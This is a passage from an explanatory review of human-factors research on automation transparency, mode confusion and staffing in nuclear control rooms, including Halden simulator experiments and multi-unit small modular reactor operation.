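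In one commentary, reviewers used the taxonomy to classify 93 studies of automated driving. They found that 82 used unexpected or hidden modes and only two used systemic failures. This weakens, at least for cars, the researchers' suggestion that experimenters almost always study a sudden, unexplained loss of automation, but it supports their view that systemic failures have received too little attention.

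The hardest objection to answer was that nobody had shown that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. The researchers accepted this and pointed to their current Halden experiments with single operators on a simulated small reactor. In the scenarios Skraaning describes, automation hides process failures, automatic systems work against each other, or automation keeps running towards its set goals after a fault has changed what the plant needs.

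The researchers first want to find out whether these failures harm performance and safety. Skraaning's October 2024 presentation covered the purpose and set-up of the experiments but not results. To answer the critics, the experiments would need to include elementary failures of similar difficulty. Otherwise, poor performance in a systemic failure might only show that the scenario was hard.

### Which displays helped at Halden

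For an operator who may have to take over, transparency is the extent to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and within what limits. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews on full-scope simulators.

In the first two experiments, displays showed the activity of interlocks, controllers, limitation systems, protection systems and automatic sequences, each of which acts on a particular part of the plant. The results appeared to confirm that transparency improves performance. In the third experiment, automation carried out procedures and controlled the plant's operation, and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not reappear.

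The first two experiments were probably the Human-Centred Automation studies of 2000 and 2001. If so, the evidence is less uniform than the summary suggests, because explicit information about automation had a clear effect only in the second study.

The third was evidently the 2009 experiment, in which crews supervised an unfamiliar automatic start-up of the whole plant. Skraaning and colleagues cite it as demonstrating that showing operators more of automation's workings can overload them and distract them from their main tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning describe transparency as one of four things the experiment varied, along with staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity.

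The benefit may have disappeared because of where the information was. When a marker beside a valve shows that an interlock is active, operators get information they already want while looking at that valve. To follow a procedure's progress on a separate display, they have to look away from the plant, read the display, and relate it to what the plant is doing. But the experiments also differed in the automation, the tasks and the operators' experience, so they can't show that separate displays caused the disappointing result. A fair test would give crews the same procedure automation, with its status shown either on a separate screen or beside the affected equipment.

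Military research on transparency has also produced mixed results. The best-known model, Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, has three levels of information: what the automation intends to do, why, and what it predicts will happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the model in 2020 and found improved task performance and trust in some experiments, weak or inconsistent effects on workload, and little evidence of better situation awareness. The tests are hard to compare because designers put different information under the same level.

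Skraaning and colleagues suggest that automation too complex to explain fully could be "translucent", giving operators a simplified reason for its decisions. For isolation software, a permanent label might show the current mode and the next step, while the reason for a mode change would appear only when an operator asked. This would limit clutter, but the mode should always stay visible because operators who don't suspect it has changed have no reason to ask.

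### Several reactors in one control room

Crews at plants with several small reactors have more modes to track. NuScale's 2020 staffing plan proposed three operators for up to twelve reactors, compared with a typical crew of three or four for one large reactor. If each of twelve reactors can be in one of three configurations, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible combinations. An operator who identifies any one reactor's configuration correctly 99% of the time would be right about all twelve 89% of the time, if the errors were independent (0.99¹² = 0.89).

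An operator may also know the correct mode for one reactor and mistakenly apply it to another. Identical displays make this mistake easier, but differences between reactors could also cause problems. Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye (2022), in *The Challenge of Assessing Human Performance and Human Reliability*, point out that a plant may add reactors over many years, with design changes between them, and might use some for electricity and others for heat or hydrogen. "Automatic" could then mean something slightly different on reactor 9 than on reactor 2.

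Pavao, Oishi and Endres de Oliveira of the University of New Mexico presented *Mode Confusion in Multi-Unit Operation of Small Modular Reactors* at the American Nuclear Society's conference *Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology* (2025). The title explicitly links mode confusion to safety, which is unusual in nuclear research. The Halden studies of several reactors have mostly examined the more general question of whether a small crew can cope.

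In the 2009 HAMMLAB experiment, crews of three controlled either one simulated plant or two at once. Blackett and colleagues report better results for crews with one plant, although those with two still completed many tasks. Surprisingly, situation awareness was higher among crews with two plants. The heavier workload may have encouraged them to use the tools for monitoring automation, or they may have kept up their awareness at the expense of other tasks. If the extra load did lead crews to use the tools, a display that shows what the automation is doing could fail because a crew with spare time sees no need to look at it.

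In a 2019 study, one operator controlled three small reactors through four increasingly complex scenarios. Workload rose, but the participants kept all three reactors under control. The study had only two participants and used a basic teaching simulator, so it is better evidence that such experiments are feasible than that one operator can safely run three reactors.

In *Staffing in small modular reactors*, Arigi and Eitrheim tested two staffing arrangements with licensed operators and six simulated reactors. The operators had no defined concept of operation, so they had to decide among themselves who was responsible for what. The researchers examined how the operators organised themselves, monitored the reactors and set priorities when one or several units failed. Working this way could cause a form of configuration confusion among the operators themselves. If one operator takes over reactor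 4 to relieve a busy colleague and a third doesn't hear, the third may direct a question or warning about reactor 4 to the wrong person. An adaptive system that also moved tasks between operators and automation would give the crew more changes to follow.

### How directly nuclear studies measure mode confusion

Very little of the nuclear evidence measures mode confusion directly. The Halden experiments on transparency and staffing deal mainly with performance, situation awareness and workload. Mode confusion may worsen these, but so can many other things. The interviews and tests with staff from five Nordic control rooms come closer, because participants described surprising behaviour when the turbine changed from manual to automatic operation. They show that the problem occurs with real equipment, but not how often it occurs or how often it leads to a wrong action.

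Event reports have a different gap, because they depend on someone noticing a problem. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Utredning och kartläggning av tillfällen då människan räddat och förbättrat en situation* (2011) surveyed events in which people rescued a situation that automation had handled wrongly or could not handle. It also drew attention to everyday corrections of automatic functions, which may matter more for safety than they seem to. Records of such corrections reveal little about cases in which an operator had the wrong mode in mind for twenty minutes and nothing exposed the mistake.

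Experimenters could measure mode confusion by pausing the simulator and asking each operator who or what is controlling a particular task, and in which mode. They would also need to record what the operators did, because the same omission can have different causes. An operator who leaves a drain line open may believe automation is closing it, or may know the task is manual but have forgotten to do it. A better mode display would help only with the mistaken belief.

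Such a test would need a lot of data. If eight crews each experienced one unannounced configuration change and all eight noticed it, the true rate of missed changes could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. To show at that level that crews miss fewer than 5% of changes, researchers would need 59 independent changes in a row without a miss. Running many changes with the same crew would be quicker, but after the first few the crew would be watching for them.
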